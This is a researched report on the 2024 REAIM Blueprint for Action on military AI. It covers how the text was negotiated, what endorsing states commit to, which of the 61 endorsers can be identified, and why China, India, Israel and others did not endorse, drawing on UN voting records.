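# Which states endorsed the REAIM 2024 Blueprint for Action, and why others did not

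## The Seoul summit and what endorsing its document meant

The REAIM Blueprint for Action is a non-binding document on the military use of artificial intelligence. Sixty-one states endorsed it at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, and about a third of the governments that attended did not. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. Companies, academics and civil society groups attend alongside officials. The first summit was meant to raise political awareness as a step towards international agreements on military AI, according to Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024), a page from the Dutch embassy in Seoul. South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and Spain hosted a third in A Coruña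 in February 2026.

The Seoul summit appears to have taken place on 9–10 September 2024, although some sources put it a day later. The host's account, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), gives 9–10 September, and Singapore's Ministry of Defence, in *Minister for Defence Attends 2nd REAIM Summit* (2024), puts the opening session on the 9th. The SIPRI Yearbook, the annual of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives 10–11 September, as does a later press release from the South Korean ministry, *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025). But the press release lists those dates as a Monday and Tuesday, which in 2024 fell on the 9th and 10th.

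### How the text came about

The Blueprint grew out of five regional consultations that South Korea and the Netherlands convened with local partners in the first half of 2024: in Singapore on 27 February, in Istanbul on 23 May, online (for Europe and North America) on 30 May, in Nairobi on 6 June and in Santiago on 14 June. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended all five. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) reports that the organizers asked governments what helped or hindered cooperation on military AI, how they saw international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applying to it, and what the next steps should be. Only 15 countries sent officials to the Singapore meeting, according to *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024), a notice from the S. Rajaratnam School of International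 Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. China and India were among them, according to *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2024), a speech by Singapore's defence minister.

Governments at the consultations broadly agreed that international law applies to military AI and that accountability for its use requires human involvement. They disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted a new treaty on military AI, while others preferred to deal with lethal autonomous weapons first or thought existing law was enough. Some liked having a forum outside the United Nations because it was flexible, while others insisted on keeping the discussion inside the UN to avoid undercutting its work. They also faced different security problems. Asian states talked about maritime borders, African states about the many armed groups on the continent, and Latin American and Caribbean states about organized crime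 more than war.

South Korea then turned these views into an outcome document. Much of the Blueprint's looseness probably comes from this stage, because a draft that called for a treaty, or ruled one out, would have lost the support of one side or the other.

On 1 August, some 40 days before the summit, South Korea briefed diplomats from around 90 countries on the programme, the logistics and the expected "deliverables" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea*, 2024). There were also online consultations on the draft, but some governments seem not to have had the text in good time. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports that at a second round of regional consultations, which REAIM's hosts held in 2025, a few states said they had taken part in the online talks and valued them, while a few others said they had first seen the text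 at the summit. It does not identify the states.

The timing mattered because approval at home can involve several steps and ministries. Some governments told the 2025 consultations that none of their ministries had clear responsibility for military AI. Others said that the hosts had sent parallel invitations to different ministries, which caused friction inside the government. A delegation that first read the Blueprint on 9 September had little chance of getting it approved by the time the summit closed on the 10th.

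### How a state endorsed it

Representatives of more than 90 states set out their national views at a ministerial roundtable on 10 September. At the closing session that followed, the Blueprint "was officially endorsed" as the summit's outcome document, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry described it as a "declarative document" with the support of 61 states, so not every state present had endorsed it. To endorse it, a government declared its support and had its name added to the list, without a vote or ratification. *Dr Ng* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, reports that Ng announced Singapore's endorsement at the summit, explained that the text matched its national and defence policies, and urged the other delegations to follow.

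Neither the Blueprint nor the host's outcome statement gives a deadline or instructions on whom a government should notify. On the day, Lee wrote in a first dispatch for Reuters, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, that it was not yet clear how many of the 96 nations present were endorsing the Blueprint. Lee's later version, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, gave the number as "about 60", and the ministry's statement of 12 September gave it as 61.

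The list also stayed open. The Blueprint closes by inviting other states to join, and companies, universities and other organizations to "support and associate with" it. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), the document of the 2026 summit, similarly begins its list of endorsing states with "As of today". The Blueprint's figure of 61 therefore counts endorsements as of September 2024, and a state missing from the list may have refused or may not yet have decided.

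### What an endorsing state accepts

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) has 20 numbered paragraphs in three groups, covering international peace and security, putting responsible AI into practice, and future governance. It is not legally binding, but a foreign or defence ministry would still read some of the paragraphs with care, because other governments can later cite them against it.

Paragraph 5, on weapons of mass destruction, is probably the most sensitive. An endorsing state stresses the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of these weapons to states or terrorist groups, and agrees that human control and involvement are "especially crucial" for all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" extends this beyond the launch order to at least some of the warning and analysis on which leaders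 would base a decision. The text does not define a critical action or describe what human control consists of, so it is unclear how much further the paragraph reaches. A nuclear-armed state could endorse it and keep using AI in its early-warning systems if it considered that people remained in control of them. The paragraph ends with a reservation, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which lets a state that wants nuclear weapons abolished endorse it without giving up that position.

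The wording on conventional force is weaker. Under paragraph 9(e), "appropriate human involvement" needs to continue in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including "appropriate measures" on human judgement and control when force is used. Each government can decide what "appropriate" means. An endorsing state does not accept a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, or promise that a person will approve each strike. In the 2025 consultations, some participants wanted the next document to specify which forms of human involvement are necessary or unacceptable for which applications, and Afina records participants asking whether "pressing a button" could meaningfully count as the human element. Paragraph 9(c) is firmer that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines", but it leaves open whether the commander, the operator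 or the developer is responsible.

Paragraph 7 is easier to accept. An endorsing state affirms that military AI must comply with international law, including "as applicable" the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. This adds no obligation, since states must already obey the law that binds them. The qualifier "as applicable" leaves each state to judge which body of law governs a given operation, and governments weigh these differently. In Latin America and the Caribbean, where security forces mostly fight organized crime, states told the 2024 consultations that human rights law concerned them more than the law of armed conflict. African states put particular weight on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and paragraph 7 allows for this by mentioning "regional instruments". The paragraph doesn't address whether existing law is sufficient.

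Paragraph 6 could have more practical consequences, depending on how states read it. It stresses the importance of "robust control and security measures" to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing harmful military AI, but the Blueprint does not define an irresponsible actor. Paragraph 5 refers to "state and non-state actors including terrorist groups", while paragraph 6 has no such wording. A government could therefore take "irresponsible actors" to mean only armed groups, or could apply it to a rival state and cite it in support of export controls. A balancing clause says that such measures should not undermine equitable access to AI, but it covers only "other non-military domains", so it does not help a country that is refused military AI it wants to buy.

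Two paragraphs reassure governments that endorsing will not constrain them. Paragraph 12 states that work on responsible military AI can go on in parallel with research, development and experimentation and does "not hamper" them, so a state that accepts it has not agreed to slow or pause any programme. The paragraph presents the absence of conflict as a fact and therefore does not address what should happen when a safeguard does delay a weapon. Paragraph 14 calls for an open and inclusive discussion, "bearing in mind" that states are at different stages in adopting military AI and come from different security environments. This reflects the findings of the regional consultations. A government with hostile neighbours could also cite it if others criticize its practice, and the text does not settle whether a difficult security environment can justify weaker safeguards.

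Paragraph 19 mentions the other places where states discuss the subject: the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament. It also takes note of a 2023 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. An endorsing state acknowledges these efforts and agrees that they should be "synergistic and complementary", but it does not thereby join the Political Declaration or take a position on where any binding rules should be negotiated.

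In late 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the UN General Assembly with the resolution that became Resolution 79/239. In February 2026, their ministers described both REAIM and the UN resolutions as "important instruments" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Joint statement between the Minister of Foreign Affairs and the Trade Minister* (2026). The first informal UN exchanges on military AI followed in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, and according to Just Security (2026) they may lead to a consolidated UN process.

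### Three commitments and no instructions

The Blueprint asks little of governments, as its verbs show. The phrase "we invite all stakeholders" introduces all 20 paragraphs, each of which opens with a verb. Five open with "recognize", four with "stress", two each with "affirm" and "acknowledge", and one each with "underscore", "encourage", "emphasize" and "note". Only paragraphs 10, 16 and 20 open with "commit". The word "must" appears only in paragraphs 7 and 9(b), where the duty is to comply with law.

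The three commitments are modest. In paragraph 10, states commit to further discussions and to promoting dialogue on developing measures for responsible military AI. Some of the measures listed are demanding, including rigorous testing, verification and accreditation, national oversight and continuous monitoring, but states commit only to discussing their development. In paragraph 16, they commit to strengthening international cooperation on capacity-building, which means helping countries that know less about the technology to catch up, but the paragraph sets no funding or timetable. In paragraph 20, they commit to continuing the dialogue. A government could endorse the Blueprint and never test a single system without breaching its terms, as long as it kept taking part in the discussion and cooperated on training.

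Some of the hosts described the document in stronger terms. Kenya's minister, Tuya, called it a "landmark resolution" and a "global commitment", according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use*, a Korean press report. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the 2023 summit had been more about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action". He said the Blueprint laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make and how they could build confidence in one another. The text only encourages the development of confidence-building and risk reduction measures, without describing any, and it contains no method of risk assessment. South Korea's foreign minister was more careful. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) called the Blueprint "a guiding framework for our future actions" and "just the beginning",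 and said that measures for implementing it still had to be developed.

Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at RSIS, thought this was the main weakness. His *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) counted the document as a step forward in building norms, and singled out what it says about nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data. But the document came with no guidance on implementation, no resources and no institution through which countries could commit any. On legal reviews, for example, paragraph 11 has states encourage one another to develop procedures for checking whether a new weapon is lawful, which does little for a defence ministry that lacks the lawyers and engineers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires countries to make such checks, but, as Harjani points out, only a few have the capacity to do so, and the Protocol does not lay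 down a method. Military AI makes the reviews harder, because a general-purpose technology is more difficult to define for review than a missile.

Harjani proposed working groups, each under one of the five co-hosts, with support from the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body the Netherlands set up after the first summit. The states that had endorsed the Blueprint would pay for the commission's extra work. Harjani also suggested making the regional consultations permanent, because they had given smaller and poorer countries a voice. Regional organizations could also help carry out the Blueprint, and many countries might be more willing to fund this work than a global body over which they have less influence.

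Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme, called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and told Reuters that moving too fast carried a very high risk of putting many countries off. The hosts' caution seems reasonable, given that roughly 30 governments did not endorse even this text, but it does not explain why the states that did endorse it could not have committed money or staff to it. Implementation was still ahead at the later summit in A Coruña, Spain, where the endorsing states declared in the outcome document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), that the time had come "to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles of 2023 and 2024.

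## Which states endorsed the Blueprint

Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint, according to the outcome statement from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which does not name them. The Blueprint does not list them either, and no complete list was found elsewhere. Published accounts confirm 17 of the states by name, which leaves at least 44 unidentified.

The ministry told the press that France, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 61, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use*. *Full statement* (2024), a copy of the text on the cybersecurity news site The Readable, adds Australia, citing a document released on 10 September. Singapore announced its own endorsement, and Kenyan Foreign Policy's *Kenya Backs ‘Blueprint’ for AI Use in Military* (2024) confirms Kenya's. Harjani,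 writing in January 2025, names Brunei and the Philippines. The other three of the 17 are Canada, Germany and the Netherlands.

| Region | Endorsing states confirmed by name |
|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| North America | Canada, United States |
| East and Southeast Asia | Brunei, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| South Asia | Pakistan |
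| Oceania | Australia |
| Africa | Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None confirmed |
| Middle East and North Africa | None confirmed |

The empty rows probably reflect gaps in the reporting. The SIPRI Yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) says the endorsing states span "all continents", so at least one should be in South America.

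Other declarations cannot reliably fill the gaps. Five of the 17 (Brunei, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine) do not appear on the list for the 2023 Call to Action published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), while China does. Reports that the summit "adopted" the Blueprint are also an unreliable guide to which states endorsed it. The Manila Times (2024) wrote that officials at a summit involving nearly 100 countries, "including the United States, China and Ukraine", had adopted it, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that China endorsed the Blueprint.

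### Why the totals differ

The host's count of 61 is the best figure for the summit itself, and Reuters's "about 60" was an approximation on the day. Palayer and Bruun give 63, as does the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), which provides the secretariat of the Global Commission on REAIM and published its figure in October 2025. Two more states probably joined after the summit, since the list stayed open. Neither source names them or gives a date, and Palayer and Bruun write as if all 63 had adopted the document in Seoul.

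Brunei and the Philippines may have endorsed the Blueprint after the summit. Harjani confirmed both endorsements four months after it. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH Renews Commitment to Promoting Rules-based Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an account of the summit dated 18 September, describes the country's statement there but does not mention an endorsement. This evidence is weak, and both states may well have endorsed at the summit.

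The attendance figures seem to differ because they are counts of different things. South Korea's ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries. Many of them were not officials. The Readable describes around 2,000 attendees from government, industry, academia and international organizations. Lee, however, reported for Reuters that 96 nations had sent government representatives. The ministry said only that government representatives from "over 90 states" attended the ministerial roundtable. The "nearly 100" in the Manila Times is presumably the 96 rounded up.

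Subtracting the 61 endorsing states from the 96 countries represented leaves 35 that did not endorse, but Reuters reported roughly 30, and TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* and other outlets repeated that figure. No source explains the difference. Perhaps a few countries had only companies or academics in Seoul, and closer to 91 or 92 governments attended, which would leave about 30. Reuters may also have used rounded numbers. Either figure is about a third of those attending.

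### Alliances and military power

Eleven of the 17 confirmed states are the United States and its treaty allies. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. This group probably makes up a smaller share of the full list, because ministries and journalists tend to name the best-known supporters first.

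Some other endorsers fit the pattern less well. Switzerland is neutral. Pakistan has close military ties with China, which did not endorse, so Pakistan's endorsement suggests that governments did not simply follow Washington or Beijing. Ukraine was using AI-enabled drones against Russia when it endorsed, and the Blueprint did not require it to stop.

Among the nuclear-armed states, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the Blueprint. China, India and Israel attended the summit but did not endorse it, and Russia was not invited. Only one side in each of three nuclear rivalries has therefore endorsed the paragraph on human control over nuclear decisions: the United States but not Russia or China, and Pakistan but not India. Such a commitment would be most valuable between rivals, since each has reason to worry about errors in the other's early-warning software.

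States also divided along different lines over the Blueprint than in the older dispute over autonomous weapons. According to Palayer and Bruun, Pakistan was among the states arguing at the 2024 meetings of the CCW expert group that a weapon breaches humanitarian law if nobody can explain its behaviour and trace it to those responsible. The United States disagreed. Pakistan also wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present, and to let them target only objects, not people. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such fixed limits, arguing that compliance with the law depends on context.

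Pakistan, the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom endorsed the Blueprint, and Israel did not. Governments with opposing views on autonomous weapons could accept the same text, most likely because it calls only for "appropriate" human involvement and does not address their dispute.

### Southeast Asia

Support was uneven within Southeast Asia. Harjani reports that by January 2025, only three of the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had endorsed the Blueprint. They were Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines.

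Of the three, Singapore and the Philippines had obvious reasons to take part. Singapore co-hosted the summit and had held the Asian consultation in February 2024, and the Philippines had held its own meeting on autonomous weapons in Manila in December 2023. Brunei had no comparable role. Earlier support was not a reliable guide either, since Malaysia endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but is not among the three.

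Harjani saw persuading more of the region to endorse as the first challenge and building capacity as the second. The obstacles to building capacity were wide differences in wealth and military strength, the superpowers' involvement in the region's politics, and ASEAN's preference for not interfering in its members' internal affairs. The superpowers' involvement could also help explain why few states in the region endorsed. A government that wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing may see little to gain from endorsing a document that only one of them has endorsed, especially when it brings no money or training. Non-interference explains less, because each government decides for itself whether to endorse.

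The other seven countries may still have been interested in the subject. ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on cooperation on AI in defence in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General that collects governments' views. Indonesia, which had not endorsed the Blueprint by Harjani's count, sent a submission for that report. The report reproduces no submission from Brunei or the Philippines, which had both endorsed the Blueprint.

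### What endorsing governments said

The governments that explained their support wanted different things from the Blueprint. The Philippines accepted it as a step that left room for a treaty. Charles Jose, the undersecretary who led the delegation, told the ministerial roundtable that military AI should follow clearly defined principles of responsible behaviour and existing international norms, but that such guidelines "should not impede the development and adoption of legally binding rules". The Blueprint does not mention a treaty, which is compatible with this position but would equally suit a government that wants no treaty.

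Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, linked the Blueprint to the United Nations, saying Kenya would be in the core group, with the Netherlands and South Korea, behind the first UN resolution on responsible military AI. In a post on X quoted by Kenyan Foreign Policy, Tuya described Kenya as "steadfast in her commitment to implementing" the Blueprint, which "advocates for transparency, accountability, and inclusivity in AI development". The Blueprint does cover accountability and inclusive discussion. Transparency is a looser description, because the word does not appear in the text and the nearest provisions concern explainable systems and the exchange of information among states.

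Kenya also had a practical interest in the Blueprint. At the Nairobi consultation in June 2024, the head of its armed forces, General Charles Kahariri, called a comprehensive regulatory framework "essential" and said it was crucial to build local capabilities to develop, deploy and regulate AI. The Blueprint's commitment to cooperate on capacity-building partly addresses these needs.

Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, said that all countries would want to use AI as fully as possible to gain an edge over their adversaries, which made agreement difficult and a common framework necessary. Singapore's Ministry of Defence also quotes Ng as welcoming "action-oriented guidelines" that would ensure appropriate human decisions "at crisis points". A small state that cannot win this competition has good reason to want limits on it, but the Blueprint does not limit how far or how fast Singapore's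 larger neighbours may adopt AI.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, put more weight on military need. He told the roundtable that AI raised fundamental ethical and legal questions and might lower the threshold for violence, but that for armed forces "not deploying an AI system can also come at high costs". He called for balancing deployment against thorough risk assessments by trained experts. A government that takes this view can endorse the Blueprint while expanding its use of military AI, and can cite paragraph 12, on research and development, as explicit justification.

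South Korea also had its own standing in mind. Its foreign ministry presented the summit as part of the country's leadership on AI rules and its role as a "global pivotal state", a foreign policy slogan of the Yoon government. Korean companies exhibited military AI in the lobby of the summit hotel and promoted their products to foreign visitors.

### Refusing and not having decided

Reuters reported that roughly 30 governments had not endorsed the Blueprint by the time of the count. This figure does not show why, but some outlets concluded from it that those governments disagreed with the text. TRT World wrote that the number illustrated "stark differences of views among stakeholders".

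Published accounts describe only a few governments as having decided not to endorse the Blueprint. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* reports that China sent a delegation, took part in the ministerial dialogue and "ultimately chose not to support the blueprint". Palayer and Bruun write that China, India and Israel "decided not to join". Most of the other governments that did not endorse it have not been named, so it is not known how many of them rejected it.

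Some governments may have run out of time, for instance if a delegation saw the text late or needed approval from several ministries. The rank of the delegations may also have mattered. The ministry counted 38 ministerial-level officials among participants from 96 countries, and at least two of the 38 were South Korean, so well over half of the countries had nobody of that rank in Seoul. An official without a minister present could still endorse with instructions from home, but would have found it harder to get them within two days.

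The vote on the UN resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea proposed that autumn also suggests that outright opposition to the Blueprint was limited. According to HCSS, 159 states voted in favour, two voted against and five abstained. Even if all seven states that voted against it or abstained had been in Seoul, more than 20 of the roughly 30 non-endorsing governments must have voted for the resolution or missed the vote. However, the resolution was less demanding than the Blueprint. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and requested a report on governments' views, and a state could support both and still object to the Blueprint or to REAIM as the forum for it.

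A government's general views on military AI also cannot establish whether it endorsed the Blueprint. In its April 2025 submission to the United Nations, Argentina supported common standards for responsible military AI, human control over critical decisions and help for countries with less technology, and it warned against premature regulation. These positions are close to the Blueprint's, but the submission does not mention REAIM or indicate whether Argentina had endorsed the document, rejected it or never taken a decision.

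## Why China, India, Israel and others did not endorse, and why Russia was absent

China's foreign ministry gave no reason for not endorsing the Blueprint, and Palayer and Bruun give none for India or Israel. Most explanations are therefore inferences by outsiders. Some are more plausible than others, given how China, India, Israel and Russia voted at the United Nations over the following months.

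### What China's government said

Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. Ma's remarks, as reported in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) by the state-run newspaper Global Times, do not openly conflict with the Blueprint. Ma told the summit that all countries, "especially the major powers", should use military AI prudently, respect one another's security concerns, and avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Ma also encouraged governments to assess risks, train personnel and manage systems by grade.

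Asked about the summit at a press conference the day after it closed, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had sent a delegation on invitation, had set out its principles of AI governance there and would "remain open and constructive". Mao also pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had launched in October 2023, but did not explain why China had not endorsed the document, as Fox News (2024) noted. The Global Times complained that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" the matter. It did not dispute that China had withheld its endorsement, and it gave no reason.

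China gave its fullest official account of its position the following year in *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, its submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI. The submission expands on the five principles Mao had listed: prudence, putting people first, using AI for good, adaptable ("agile") governance and multilateralism. Much of it is close to the Blueprint. China holds that humans bear final responsibility and must control weapon systems, that military AI must comply with humanitarian law, and that states should reduce the risk of proliferation without obstructing innovation or peaceful use.

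China's submission goes further than the Blueprint in saying that states, especially large ones, should not use AI to seek "absolute military advantage" or to harm the reasonable security interests of others. The Blueprint does not call on any state to give up a military lead. If the United States is ahead, such a rule would constrain it more than China, so it is not clear how much restraint China was offering.

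The submission supports a role for the UN and a governance framework with universal participation and broad consensus. It also welcomes "inclusive" platforms for discussion but does not mention REAIM. The Blueprint, which has 61 endorsements and came from a summit that excluded Russia, falls well short of universal participation, but so did the 2023 Call to Action, which China endorsed.

### Outside explanations for China's decision

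The most common explanation for China's decision not to endorse is its rivalry with the United States. In *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024), Woojoo Hong reports that some observers suspected China of wanting to build AI into its armed forces as fast as possible. American restrictions on advanced chips had already slowed China down, and Hong argues that Beijing was wary of endorsing any framework that might hinder its goal of leading the world in AI and military technology by 2030.

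This argument fits the Blueprint's text poorly, since the text does not require any state to slow its military programmes. The United States also endorsed the Blueprint while in the same race. The argument is more plausible if Beijing worried about what the Blueprint might become or how other governments might cite it.

Chip controls could also have influenced China's decision not to endorse, if Chinese officials read the Blueprint's paragraph on "irresponsible actors" as support for export controls aimed at China. On 6 November 2024 China's representative complained to a UN committee that restrictions on cutting-edge technology held back developing countries and damaged supply chains, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. However, the complaint came in a debate about peaceful uses, and the representative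 did not connect it with the Blueprint.

Hong also suggests that China may have felt it was already playing a larger part in setting global norms. Its delegation raised China's own initiative at the ministerial roundtable in Seoul, and on 1 July 2024 the General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Hong reads this as a preference for UN-led frameworks over those China sees as dominated by the West. This explanation fits better with what Chinese officials said. It cannot be the whole explanation, since China endorsed the 2023 document, which also came from outside the UN, but Beijing may have been content to discuss principles at REAIM and less willing to let the forum develop them further.

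Arthur Herman, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, went further, telling Fox News that China is "always wary" of international agreements it has not helped to design and sees them as attempts to limit its use of AI for military advantage. "Always" is an overstatement, because China joined both the Call to Action and the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, issued at a British summit in November 2023. Chinese officials had also attended the regional consultation in Singapore, which was part of the preparations for Seoul.

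In both the REAIM and AI safety summit series, China supported the first document but not the second. South Korea hosted the second AI safety summit in May 2024, and China did not join the ministerial statement there. Palayer and Bruun describe China's reasons as unclear, and mention speculation that the summit could be seen as promoting a Western-centric view of AI governance. China may have become less willing to support such summits in general, or the second document in each series may have been more demanding than the first. Two cases are too few to tell which, but they make it less likely that a detail of the Blueprint's wording explains China's decision.

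### Did China refuse to keep AI away from nuclear weapons?

The Blueprint does not ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but the headline of an AFP report in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), implies that it does and that China rejected human control over those weapons. The report contains no evidence that China objected to the Blueprint's paragraph on nuclear weapons. The Chinese embassy in Seoul had not answered AFP's request for comment.

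Two months later, China accepted the central idea of the Blueprint's paragraph on nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's paragraph also covers actions that inform such a decision, and China may have objected to that broader scope. It may also have preferred to give this assurance directly to the United States rather than as one of many endorsing states.

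Xi reached a further understanding with Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the American account, both leaders believe that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). This appears to go beyond nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work. An understanding from 2026 is also weak evidence of the Chinese government's views in September 2024.

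In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, although all three had endorsed the Blueprint. Israel and Russia also voted against it. China and India did not, but they may have supported it, abstained or missed the vote. Endorsing the Blueprint was evidently a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed state would vote on a more strongly worded UN resolution on the same subject.

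### What the UN votes add

The Netherlands and South Korea submitted their draft resolution on military AI on 15 October 2024, five weeks after the summit. Non-endorsing states could now support similar ideas in a different forum. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes the resulting resolution as the General Assembly's first on the subject. A government that wanted the UN to deal with military AI as a whole therefore had no such process to cite when it was deciding about the Blueprint.

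States voted on the draft twice. The First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament and security, approved it on 6 November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 79/239 on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Palayer and Bruun combine the December date with the committee's vote figures. UN voting records show that no state changed sides. Syria abstained in November and did not vote in December, and the total in favour fell because more states, including Senegal and Uganda, did not vote.

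The committee also voted separately on 13 paragraphs. Russia, Iran and Israel had requested votes on the draft, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a record of the session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The November votes in the table come from the committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024).

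| State | Blueprint, September 2024 | Draft as a whole, 6 November | The 13 paragraphs, 6 November | Resolution 79/239, 24 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Did not endorse | For | For all 13 | For |
| India | Did not endorse | For | For 11, abstained on 2 | For |
| Israel | Did not endorse | For | For 12, against 1 | For |
| Russia | Not invited | Against | Against 6, abstained on 7 | Against |

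China voted for every paragraph, including those affirming that international law, such as human rights law, applies to military AI, so general principles were probably not the obstacle in Seoul.

India abstained on those two paragraphs. In explanation, India (2024) stated that humanitarian law governs armed conflict, that India "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law" in such conflict, and that human rights law is outside the First Committee's remit. India (2025) repeated the reservation almost word for word at the vote on the follow-up resolution.

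The Blueprint's paragraph on international law also mentions human rights law, which could be part of the reason India did not endorse. At the UN, India could abstain on two paragraphs and still vote for the resolution, but governments endorsed the Blueprint as a whole. However, the Blueprint applies human rights law only "as applicable", which would have let India keep to its own view. India's explanation concerns the resolution and does not mention Seoul.

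Israel voted against only one paragraph of the 2024 UN resolution, a procedural request for the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. Argentina also opposed that paragraph. Israel still contributed to the report, and opened its submission by noting that the concept of AI is "subject to a range of possible interpretations". In 2025 Israel voted against the whole follow-up resolution, which provided for three days of talks among member states. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, also voted against the 2025 one and warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

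This suggests that Israel is wary of processes that could produce rules, and it may have seen the Blueprint as the start of one. The war in Gaza may have been another motive. Reports that Israel was using AI to select targets there had already drawn criticism, and if Israel had endorsed the Blueprint, critics could have cited it against the country. But Ukraine was also using AI in a war and endorsed. No Israeli statement about the Seoul summit supports either motive.

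These governments' support for Resolution 79/239 suggests that they objected to the forum that produced the Blueprint rather than to its content, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Palayer and Bruun write that the resolution carried the spirit of the Blueprint into the UN but left out weapons of mass destruction. Because both the forum and the content changed, a state that disliked only the nuclear paragraph would have voted the same way as one that disliked only REAIM. The Biden–Xi statement makes the forum the more likely explanation for China, but there is no comparable evidence for India and Israel.

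The three were also more cautious about autonomous weapons. All of them abstained on 2 December 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a resolution setting up talks on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (University of Padova Human Rights Centre). India (2024) explained that it considered the CCW expert group the appropriate forum. Resolution 79/239 avoided this dispute by asking the Secretary-General to concentrate on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The Blueprint, however, deals with human judgement over the use of force, which may have made it harder for the three to accept. But Ukraine endorsed the Blueprint and later abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution too.

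### Other governments

The UN votes suggest why some governments not named in published accounts of the summit may have declined to endorse the Blueprint. India was not the only state to withhold support over human rights law. Fifteen states abstained on the operative paragraph that mentions it, more than on any other paragraph, including Algeria, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia and Mauritius. Any of them that attended the summit might have had the same objection to the Blueprint.

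Some governments may also have declined to endorse because they wanted a treaty and feared that a voluntary document would reduce the pressure to negotiate one. In April 2024, members of the West African bloc ECOWAS called for urgent talks on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. But the Philippines endorsed the Blueprint although it wanted to leave room for a treaty, so this preference alone was not enough to stop a state from endorsing.

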